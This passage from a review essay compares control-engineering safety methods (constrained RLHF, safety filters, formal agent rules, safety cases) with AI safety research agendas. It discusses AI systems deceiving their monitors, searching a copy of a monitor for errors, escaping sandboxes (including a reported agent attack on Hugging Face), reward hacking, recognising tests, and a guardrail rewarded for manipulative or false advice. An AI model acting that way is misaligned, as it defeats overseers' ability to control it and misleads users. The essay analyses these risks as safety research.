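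Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Training with the lowest and highest weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier that changed during training. This supports Ramirez and colleagues' argument for using limits rather than penalties.

By the last round, the cost model correctly classified only about 86 per cent of test responses as harmful or harmless. A chatbot trained against it can therefore learn to write harmful responses that the cost model classifies as harmless. The annotators' figure of 2.45 per cent is better evidence than any score from the cost model, but it covers only single question-and-answer exchanges.

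Later researchers have mostly kept this design and changed the limit or the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of these variants. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the chatbot to be safe with high statistical confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just their average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* also introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes.

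Other papers address the training itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for needing a lot of memory and computation because it trains three models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) tries to reduce the oscillation that changing multipliers cause. It also notes that earlier theory assumes training can find the exact best policy, which may be impossible with a large neural network. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only above the limit. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues tried do not rule this out, because their penalty applied to every response and so behaves differently.

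*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that take images as well as text. All these methods depend on somebody's measure of harm, and they often use the same one. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests a new algorithm with the combined reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. That cost model misclassifies responses about as often as the one described above.

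### A conversation as a feedback loop

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that judging one response at a time misses harm that depends on what the user does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl seems harmless, but the child may take a metal one and later put it in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

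They therefore describe a conversation as a control problem. The state includes the situation in the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation. The chatbot acts by sending messages, and the person's replies and physical actions then change the state. The objective includes what people value, and their critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, become hard limits.

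The safety value has the same form as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the person's behaviour in place of the disturbances. It is the smallest margin if the chatbot does its best to prevent harm and the person does the worst thing that the designers consider plausible. If the designers include a child who ignores every warning, the chatbot can hardly give any cooking advice, but if they leave out careless children, the analysis does not protect those children.

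Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the definition of failure: rules written by designers, common sense already present in the model, direct feedback from users (about an allergy, for instance), and needs inferred from a person's behaviour. They informally tested the model's common sense by showing GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helped a child make popcorn, and asking whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under its cover. This is encouraging, but the question hinted that something might be wrong. A safety filter would have to notice the danger without that hint, and before the chatbot sent its advice.

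### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, tested a version of this idea in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which they presented at the 2026 IASEAI conference. Most guardrails for language models classify a proposed output and block it if it looks unsafe. Blocking doesn't help if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car keeps moving. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

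The designers define failure by its outcome in the world. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping assistant it is the budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard is itself a small language model. It reads a description of the situation and estimates how small the margin will become after each possible action. It learns this from a simulator, using the rule

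Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over b of Q(z′, b) }

Here z is the model's representation of what it has read, a is the action, s′ is the true next state in the simulator, ℓ is the margin, and z′ is the model's next representation. This rule is close to the one used in reachability, but it uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning, and a neural network instead of a grid. ReGuard allows the agent's proposed action if the estimate for that action is positive. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

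#### Driving

Pandya and colleagues do not recommend that language models drive cars. They chose driving because control theory provides a reference answer. The simulated car travels at a constant 10 metres per second and cannot brake. Every half second, the controller reads a text description of the car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. It has to reach the end of a track with two obstacles. In the first test, each controller steered all the time:

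| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller, given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small language model trained to copy the reference | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the reference controller even though it received only text. The reference controller also failed in 13.2 per cent of runs, so failure may have been unavoidable from some starting positions. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o favours ReGuard, which had 66 hours of training on this task when the other two had none. The small model trained on another model's judgements is a fairer comparison, and ReGuard did much better than that model.

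ReGuard's monitor approved too many unsafe actions. It correctly approved 99 per cent of the proposed actions after which its fallback policy could still keep the car safe, but it also approved 44 per cent of those after which the fallback could not. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem requires a correct monitor, so it does not apply to this guardrail. GPT-5, by contrast, recognised 92 per cent of the unsafe actions but approved only 2 per cent of the safe ones.

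The team then used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models. Without retraining, it achieved a higher success rate with each model than the alternatives did. One alternative was a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, trained to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused an action. Its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. Giving it a recovery policy hardly helped, because a crash one step away was often unavoidable.

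#### Shopping

In the shopping simulation, an agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items under a budget of $50 before checkout, and can remove at most five items. Suppose the prices are $30, $25, $20, $15, $14, $10, $10, $9, $9 and $7. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $45, which is within the budget. But if the agent removes the $7 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $52, so it is already certain to fail even though it has four removals left.

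Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on eight carts. It brought seven under budget (87.5 per cent), while three small Llama models without safety training each managed four or five (50 to 62.5 per cent). With so few carts, this difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also managed seven, without special training. The test did not measure whether the remaining items were the ones the customer most wanted.

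#### Advice to a driver

In the third simulation, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could identify the safe choice.

The training helped mainly when the driver was hard to persuade. When the trained model gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver failed in 15.1 per cent of runs, compared with 16.6 per cent when the advice came from an untrained version of the same model. The stubborn driver failed in 46.5 per cent of runs with the trained model's advice and 56.7 per cent with the untrained model's.

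In another test, ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor predicted danger. With advice, the ordinary driver's failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent of runs, and the stubborn driver's fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. ReGuard still intervened at most steps, 62 per cent of them with the ordinary driver and 72 per cent with the stubborn one.

With the stubborn driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put its instruction in capital letters. That was reasonable here, but the training rewards any message that keeps the car safe, even a false one. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that people could misuse similar methods to manipulate users.

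### Formal rules for what agents may do

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing explicit rules about an agent's actions. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a bank transfer and the recipient is not a family member, the program must ask the user to confirm. Other responses include stopping the agent, carrying out a predefined action, and having a language model reconsider the plan.

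In tests, these rules stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios. Each check took only milliseconds, but checks are of little use against hazards that no rule covers. The results were worse when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. For the household robot, about 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

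*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that an agent will follow rules about the order of its actions. The system, Agent-C, keeps a log of each tool the agent uses, with its inputs and output. When the agent proposes another action, Agent-C adds it to the log and translates the log and the rules into logical formulas. A program called a solver then looks for a way to make all the formulas true together. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. If not, the agent has to propose something else, and after a set number of failed attempts it receives an error message.

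For example, a shop's assistant must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The formal rule requires that the assistant has already searched successfully for the customer's email address and that the account it found owns the order. In one test without Agent-C, an assistant guarded by DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, disclosed order details to a user it had not identified.

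Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log satisfied the rules before an action, it still satisfies them after any action Agent-C allows. The proof does not depend on how the language model works. Temporal logic is now the main language for specifying agent safety, but its standard form treats a system as either satisfying a rule or not. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models behave partly at random, so their safety is a matter of probability. Agent-C avoids this difficulty by checking each action after the model proposes it, so it does not have to predict what the model will do.

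They tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline:

| Model | Followed the policies, alone and with Agent-C | Completed the task within the policies, alone and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% and 100% | 71.8% and 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% and 100% | 66.1% and 70.6% |

Open-weight models followed the policies 38 per cent of the time on average without a guardrail, 74 per cent with DynaGuard, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. The theorem already implies full compliance with the formal rules, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative.

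The guarantee covers the agent's tool use but not what it writes to the customer, so an agent could follow every rule and still give false information about a refund. The guarantee also depends on no other program changing the shop's records during the check.

Agent-C's test is also weaker than a shield's. It allows an action if some later sequence of actions would satisfy the rules. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because it could close the file later. The agent might then stop without closing it. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error. A shield would let the agent open the file only if the agent could be sure of closing it.

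Translating a policy into logic can also introduce mistakes. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. The shop's software may check this elsewhere, but the proof about Agent-C does not cover that check.

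### What is lost without a known model

ReGuard uses the mathematics of safety filters, but the guarantees of the original filters came from a model of the machine and limits on the disturbances. In the shopping task, a short program could remove the most expensive items one at a time until the total was within the budget or no removals were left. Simple arithmetic proves that this works whenever any choice of items to remove would. ReGuard instead learned a strategy from examples, and its seven successes in eight tests do not prove that it will succeed with other carts.

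For most tasks given to language models, nobody can write such a program. The agent sees a text description of the world, which may fit several situations. If a description of a road doesn't mention ice, the agent can't tell whether the road is icy. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious filter should consider every situation that fits the text, but for simplicity they assume that each representation corresponds to one situation.

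Their general formula also averages over possible outcomes, whereas reachability considers the worst case. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a margin of 5 metres and a 10 per cent chance of making the car overshoot the safe limit by 10 metres. The average margin is 3.5 metres, so a filter based on the average allows the action, but one based on the worst case blocks it. The choice between them made no difference in the driving simulation, where each action had only one possible result, but it could matter a lot with real people.

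It would also be very hard to prove that ReGuard's estimates are correct. Verification tools have checked networks that certify safe sets for systems with two to six variables, but ReGuard's input for the driving task contains almost 380,000 numbers. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that statistical tests could provide one with a stated level of confidence. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that these would not rule out very rare disasters.

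Agent-C shows that engineers can still prove that a system follows its rules when a language model chooses the actions, provided a program can check those rules exactly. A program can look up which account owns an order in a database, but it can't look up whether advice about a bowl will lead to a fire or whether a remark hurt the person who read it. For harms like these, developers have to rely on a learned prediction or on human judgement, and even the annotators for Safe RLHF agreed about safety only two-thirds of the time.

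## Published arguments: how the other two uses regard this work

Agent-C and ReGuard apply engineering methods to language models. The researchers who set the agendas for work on accidents and on catastrophe have a more mixed view of those methods.

### Safe exploration in the 2016 agenda

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The word "unexpected" makes this meaning narrower than the engineering one. The collisions that a constrained MDP permits would be harmful, but the designer expected them, so they would not be accidents in this sense.

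"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups five problems by where the design went wrong. If the objective is wrong, the system may damage things the objective does not mention (negative side effects) or score well in a way that defeats the objective's purpose (reward hacking). If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the system has to extrapolate from a few checks (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while it learns (safe exploration) or when conditions differ from those in training (distributional shift).

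Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. They warn that a learner with a sophisticated exploration strategy may be more dangerous than one that acts at random, because it can stick to a bad plan for a long time. Engineers often avoid the problem with a hard-coded override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for a system that runs a power grid.

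"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six routes to safer exploration. For example, a learner can try to avoid bad outcomes instead of maximising its average reward, copy expert demonstrations, practise in a simulator, or ask a person before it does anything risky. Asking a person may not work, because a learner may take too many actions, or act too fast, for anyone to judge them.

The remaining two routes come close to methods that control engineers already used. In "bounded exploration", the learner experiments freely inside a region from which it can recover, as a drone can when it is high above the ground. Amodei and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover here, and see a link with H-infinity control, a branch of control theory in which engineers design for the worst disturbance. "Trusted policy oversight" works on the principle of run-time assurance: the learner may take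 any action from which a trusted policy could still recover, such as a dive that leaves enough time to pull out.

Control theory also appears under two of the other problems. To limit side effects, the agenda suggests starting from a policy known to be safe and improving on it, an approach it compares to reachability analysis. For distributional shift, it suggests giving machine-learning systems a contract, a statement of the conditions under which they will work. Most systems have only an implicit contract that they work if the world resembles the training data. Reachability analysis could provide a better one, because the system would improve its performance only in ways that always let a known cautious policy reach a safe region.

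Even so, in 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed the people who develop such methods as a separate community. They praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible". They also said that the "futurist community" had studied superintelligence but not modern machine learning. They thus treated their own research on accidents as distinct from the work of both groups.

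The comment on verification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" needs two qualifications. The paper says researchers had verified the "entire" collision avoidance system, but Jeannin and colleagues' proofs covered the system's advice under precise assumptions about how the aircraft would respond. Only a year later, Reluplex proved properties of neural networks designed for the same system, although verification remains difficult for many larger networks.

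Amodei and colleagues also asked for a suite of simulated environments with conceptually different dangers, so that a learner could not succeed by memorising one kind. Amodei later co-wrote the paper that introduced Safety Gym, which met part of this request.

### What the 2021 agenda kept

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, presented what they called a revised and expanded list. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The new list has four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which means protection against problems around a system, such as cyberattacks. The five older problems fared very differently:

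| Problem in 2016 | Treatment in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Renamed "unintended consequences" and placed under alignment |
| Reward hacking | Renamed "proxy gaming" and placed under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading, though work on honest models is meant to help human monitors |
| Safe exploration | No heading, and one sentence under alignment about teaching systems to obey constraints |
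| Distributional shift | Expanded into robustness to rare and extreme events |

The sentence on constraints cites the Safety Gym paper, and the same paragraph goes on to discuss systems that seek power or try to preserve themselves. Learning under a limit on harm had thus become one possible tool for alignment, whereas safe exploration had previously been a problem in its own right.

Some engineering ideas continued under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a detector of unusual events could trigger a fail-safe policy, which is again run-time assurance. They also recommend research on certifying that small changes to an input cannot fool a network, which the verification competitions also work on.

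An appendix rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Unintended consequences, the heading that includes constraints, gets two for importance, three for neglect and one for tractability. The tractability rating may suit unanticipated harms, but it seems too pessimistic for learning under a stated limit. The Lagrangian algorithms in Safety Gym had already removed nearly all of the excess cost, although they lost most of the reward.

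Hendrycks and colleagues expect software safety methods not to carry over to machine learning, because methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software. A neural network has no readable instructions, its parts are hard to separate, and a short patch cannot correct its errors. These are good reasons to doubt code inspection, but they matter less for a safety filter, which checks each proposed action regardless of how the network produced it.

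They are much more willing to borrow from the way hazardous industries organise themselves. They cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They suggest that the kind of organisation that runs nuclear plants and aircraft carriers with relatively few disasters may also run future machine-learning systems. They call detectors of unusual events a crucial tool for such organisations. They adopt the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes.

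### Criticism from system safety

Some critics also thought the 2016 agenda had borrowed too little from engineering. Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the agenda's five problems with real failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that others had cited as early as 2022.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Both companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software, so they regard the public as part of the experiment. In Tempe, Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved, but according to the crash investigators "they rarely did so". In Florida, the driver could have overridden the car's software at any time, so machine-learning researchers would call the Tesla safely interruptible, but the driver relied on it too much and didn't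 intervene.

Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. They argue that this made it slow to adapt. In 2018, for example, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer after trials of a new drug on 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. Watson would not have changed its advice because of four cases. This shows a weakness of the approach but doesn't explain why the project failed, because the hospital had abandoned it before 2018.

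Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should cover mistakes in building and maintaining systems, test its problem descriptions against real cases, and involve the people a system affects. They object to the assumption that safety is mainly about the developer's control over rewards, training and the system's actions.

The Tempe crash supports Raji and Dobbe on the importance of management, but their reading stretches the meaning of exploration. Uber took a risk by testing an unfinished product, but the car did not try a risky action in order to learn from it. A safe exploration algorithm would therefore not have helped, whereas better supervision might have. These cases also do not show that technical faults are secondary. If Uber's software had recognised the woman and braked, the operator's inattention would not have led to her death. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to illustrate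 an argument, so the cases cannot show how often each kind of cause occurs.

Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, developed the criticism further. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws lessons for AI from Nancy Leveson's work and defines an AI system as the software plus the people and institutions around it. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same position.

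*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the argument furthest. It holds that claims about a component's safety are meaningless without a context of use, and that safety engineers aim to eliminate losses in every situation they foresee, whereas risk management keeps the probability of a loss below a tolerable level. By the paper's standard, neither a constrained MDP nor a favourable crash rate would establish safety. That is too strict as a description of engineering practice, since UL 4600 asks companies to argue that their vehicles are acceptably safe. But the paper is right about context, as the collision over Überlingen shows, because the aircraft collided even though TCAS was working.

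### Agendas aimed at catastrophe

Andrew Critch's 2020 essay *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* defines AI safety broadly enough to include the safety of self-driving cars, and treats existential safety, the prevention of human extinction, as an extreme special case. Critch rates ten research areas by how much they help with existential safety, and neither safe reinforcement learning nor control is among them. The closest is robustness to conditions unlike those in training, which scores 1 out of 10. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, scores 8.

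He gives the low score partly because companies already want robust products and will pay for the research. That affects how much an extra researcher would add, but has little bearing on how much the problem matters. The companies' financial incentive is also limited, because a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even from an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion.

Another objection to the score is that robustness and alignment overlap. A model might pursue the right goal in training and a different one after release, when it has more freedom to act. This is a central worry in alignment research, and it is also a robustness failure, because the model fails when conditions change. Critch's rating makes more sense for the kind of robustness that companies usually measure, such as whether a car recognises a stop sign in fog.

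A longer report from the same year, ARCHES (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*) by Critch and David Krueger, does include formal verification of machine-learning systems among its research directions. Hendrycks and colleagues single out ARCHES for discussing safety when a system has several stakeholders. That emphasis helps explain Critch's ratings, because if the main danger comes from many companies and AI systems interacting, making one system robust will not remove it.

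Some alignment researchers want a much closer connection with engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both known for warning about catastrophe, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

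This proposal makes it possible to test four common arguments that engineering methods cannot solve the alignment problem.

### The specification may be wrong

Every method described so far requires someone to specify what counts as harm. For a car, a list that starts with collisions covers much of it. But if the specification for the system told to eliminate queues in a country's transport forbade only collisions and queues, the system could meet it by keeping everybody at home, and a proof that it met the specification would be correct.

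Learning the specification from people does not remove the difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a system to score well on a learned measure rewards it for finding that measure's mistakes. Their example is a program that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The cost model in Safe RLHF misclassified about one test response in seven, so a chatbot trained against it would have many mistakes to find.

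Defenders of guaranteed safety can reply that a specification only needs to exclude the worst outcomes, not include everything people value, and that some of those outcomes are easier to describe than a good life. For example, a rule that no program in a training cluster may connect to the internet is short, and a computer can check it.

This reply works for narrow rules, but a narrow rule may cover only one route to the harm. A model that never connects to the internet could still write flawed code, which an employee then copies and releases. A further rule about released code would have to define which code is flawed. Even for ACAS Xu, which chooses among only five pieces of advice, one of the properties that researchers checked turned out to be a poor description of what the developers wanted.

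### Nobody may have a usable model of the world

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers are physical. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA can never produce anything harmful would require a model of which sequences harm people, and biology is far too complicated for that.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a perfect world model. The model can include probabilities, and it can be deliberately pessimistic, like the shield for the hot-water tank, which accounted for every possible rate of inflow. They also expect AI to help experts write much larger models than people could write alone.

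Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then supports a promise only that the probability of disaster is at most about 1 in 1,000. Proving a limit of one in a billion would barely change that figure, because it depends almost entirely on a judgement, which no theorem supplies, about how likely the model is to leave out something important.

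A monitor can reduce this risk by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a cautious policy when the two differ. The car could slow down if its brakes were weaker than the model assumed. This helps when errors can be detected early and a cautious policy exists, but it would do little against a pathogen that spread for weeks before anybody fell ill. The argument about world models is therefore weak for machines whose motion engineers can measure, but strong for biology, politics and persuasion, where many of the feared catastrophes would begin.

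### The system may work against its checks

Unlike a gust of wind, a capable AI with the wrong goal might look for the weakest point in a controller. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when researchers were observing them and behaved differently afterwards, and Volkswagen cars built to evade emissions monitors. They worry that training could unintentionally reward an AI for similar deception if the deception helped it win human approval.

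The argument fails against the basic theory of safety filters. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem holds whatever the ordinary policy proposes, even if that policy is trying to cause a crash. Reachability analysis already assumes an opponent who does the worst thing possible within stated limits. The argument also fails against proofs that a small, separate program can check, because the program will reject a false step even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof.

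The theorem assumes, however, that the monitor is correct and that the system can act only through the filter. If a learned monitor wrongly approves one unsafe action in 1,000, a careless system that proposes one unsafe action has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it approved. A system that can privately test 1,000 different unsafe actions on a copy of the monitor has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, assuming the errors are independent. The monitor's error rate on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to its performance against a system that searches for its errors.

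Such a system might also find a way round the filter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as evidence against relying on sandboxing alone to contain capable models. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. Its specification can be very simple, but it is hard to make sure that the real hardware and software have no other way out.

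Guaranteed safety has a version of the same problem if AI helps to write the world model. An AI could leave out the one mechanism that its plan exploits, and the proof would still be valid. People would have to find the omission, and that could take a while. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the flaw in a published proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for years.

### The methods may not scale

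Reachability grids work for up to about six variables, and verification tools still struggle with some fairly small image networks. Nobody can expect a similar proof that a large language model will never help cause a disaster.

Dalrymple and colleagues can largely avoid this objection, because a verifier can check what the model produces, such as a plan for balancing an electricity grid or a small controller for a machine, without analysing the whole model. ARIA's programme calls such a verifier a gatekeeper. Agent-C already acts as one for an agent's use of tools.

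The difficulty is then in checking the outputs. A program can check whether a plan keeps every power line below its maximum load, but not whether advice to a government or a thousand-page research proposal is safe. Developers could restrict AI to outputs that a program can check, but they would lose much of a general assistant's usefulness, and a competitor might not accept the same restriction.

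People's limits also matter whenever a person has to approve the specification or the world model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became much more capable than people could understand. On this view, faster verification tools would not be enough, because people would also have to understand what the tools had verified.

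The argument from scale is the weakest of the four where a program can check the output. It adds little elsewhere, because a proof would already be impossible without a specification. A system that can search for mistakes makes every other weakness worse, since it may find the one case that the specification or the world model left out.

### The safety case as a borrowed tool

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have borrowed the safety case, an engineering tool that does not require a proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that these developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. "Safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable, as in the standards for cars.

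OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

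The timing makes engineering sense because an agent with access to tools can do damage while it is still in training, whereas a car's dangerous period begins when it reaches the road. The guidelines treat training itself as hazardous, much as accident researchers did when they wrote about safe exploration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

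Many of the recommendations are similar to practices in safety engineering. One is that developers keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, as a flight recorder does. Another is that they let partly trained models attack the sandbox to find its weak points, subject to a safety analysis, which resembles adaptive stress testing. A third is that a live monitor catch as many harmful actions as possible and alert a member of staff.

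IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. The monitor acts as the safety filter and the pause as its fallback policy. The pause is safe only if it comes early enough. If the limit were ten minutes, an agent acting once a second could take 600 more actions before the run stopped.

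Other recommendations have no obvious counterpart in the control of cars and aircraft. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set threshold. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that grade the model. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. Both precautions respond to the argument about systems that work against their checks.

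OpenAI has therefore borrowed the form of the safety case, along with monitoring, incident records and approval before each stage, but it is much less clear what evidence a safety case for a frontier model could contain. An engineer writing one for a car can state the failure set, estimate how often each hazard occurs, and later compare the estimates with an operating record. Nobody has an agreed list of failures for frontier models or a long record of similar models, and each new model may differ from the last in important ways.

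To support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a monitor misses at most one harmful action in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 staged attempts without a miss. A company could run that many, but the result would apply to real attempts only if they resembled the staged ones, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently during them.

Using several layers of protection raises a similar problem. OpenAI's post on managing frontier risk, published in November, describes four layers. If each failed independently in one case in 100, all four would fail in one case in 100 million. But if a single cause, such as a model clever enough to deceive the monitor and escape the sandbox, defeated every layer in one case in 10,000, total failure would be 10,000 times as likely as that calculation suggests. A safety case that relies on layers needs evidence that they do not fail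 for the same reason.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from safety engineering and law at the University of York, call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case applies to a given context, so it is particularly hard to make one for a general-purpose model, which people will use for tasks its developers have not thought of.

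The reviewers' independence is also limited. According to IT之家, the guidelines say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should have a veto, but the reviewers it names, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, work for the company. The guidelines would also make the managers in charge of training answerable for safety in their performance reviews. This is a sensible response to the kind of failure Raji and Dobbe describe, in which a company has a safety procedure but seldom uses it. Outsiders would still need records showing that the reviewers sometimes use their vetoes.

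By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, who are to complement the safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

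One of the four, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not produce it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are much closer to the claims in an engineer's safety case than a general statement that a model is aligned would be, because evidence could disprove any of them.

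Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI now wants every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI would still decide for itself whether its safety case was good enough to continue training, whereas an airline cannot approve its own aircraft's collision avoidance system.

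## Literature counts and institutions: who counts this work as AI safety

Research agendas show what a few influential people think of the engineering work. Literature counts cover far more papers, but they differ widely even on the size of the field. One review included 383 papers on AI safety, while one organisation estimates that about 45,000 were published between 2018 and 2023. Much of the difference comes from where people search, which terms they use and which results they exclude. These choices also determine whether safe reinforcement learning counts as AI safety.

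### Counts that include safe reinforcement learning

The smaller figure comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large research databases, for papers that combined their safety keywords with a mention of AI or machine learning. They also followed citations from 11 influential works. They found 2,783 candidates in total and kept 383.

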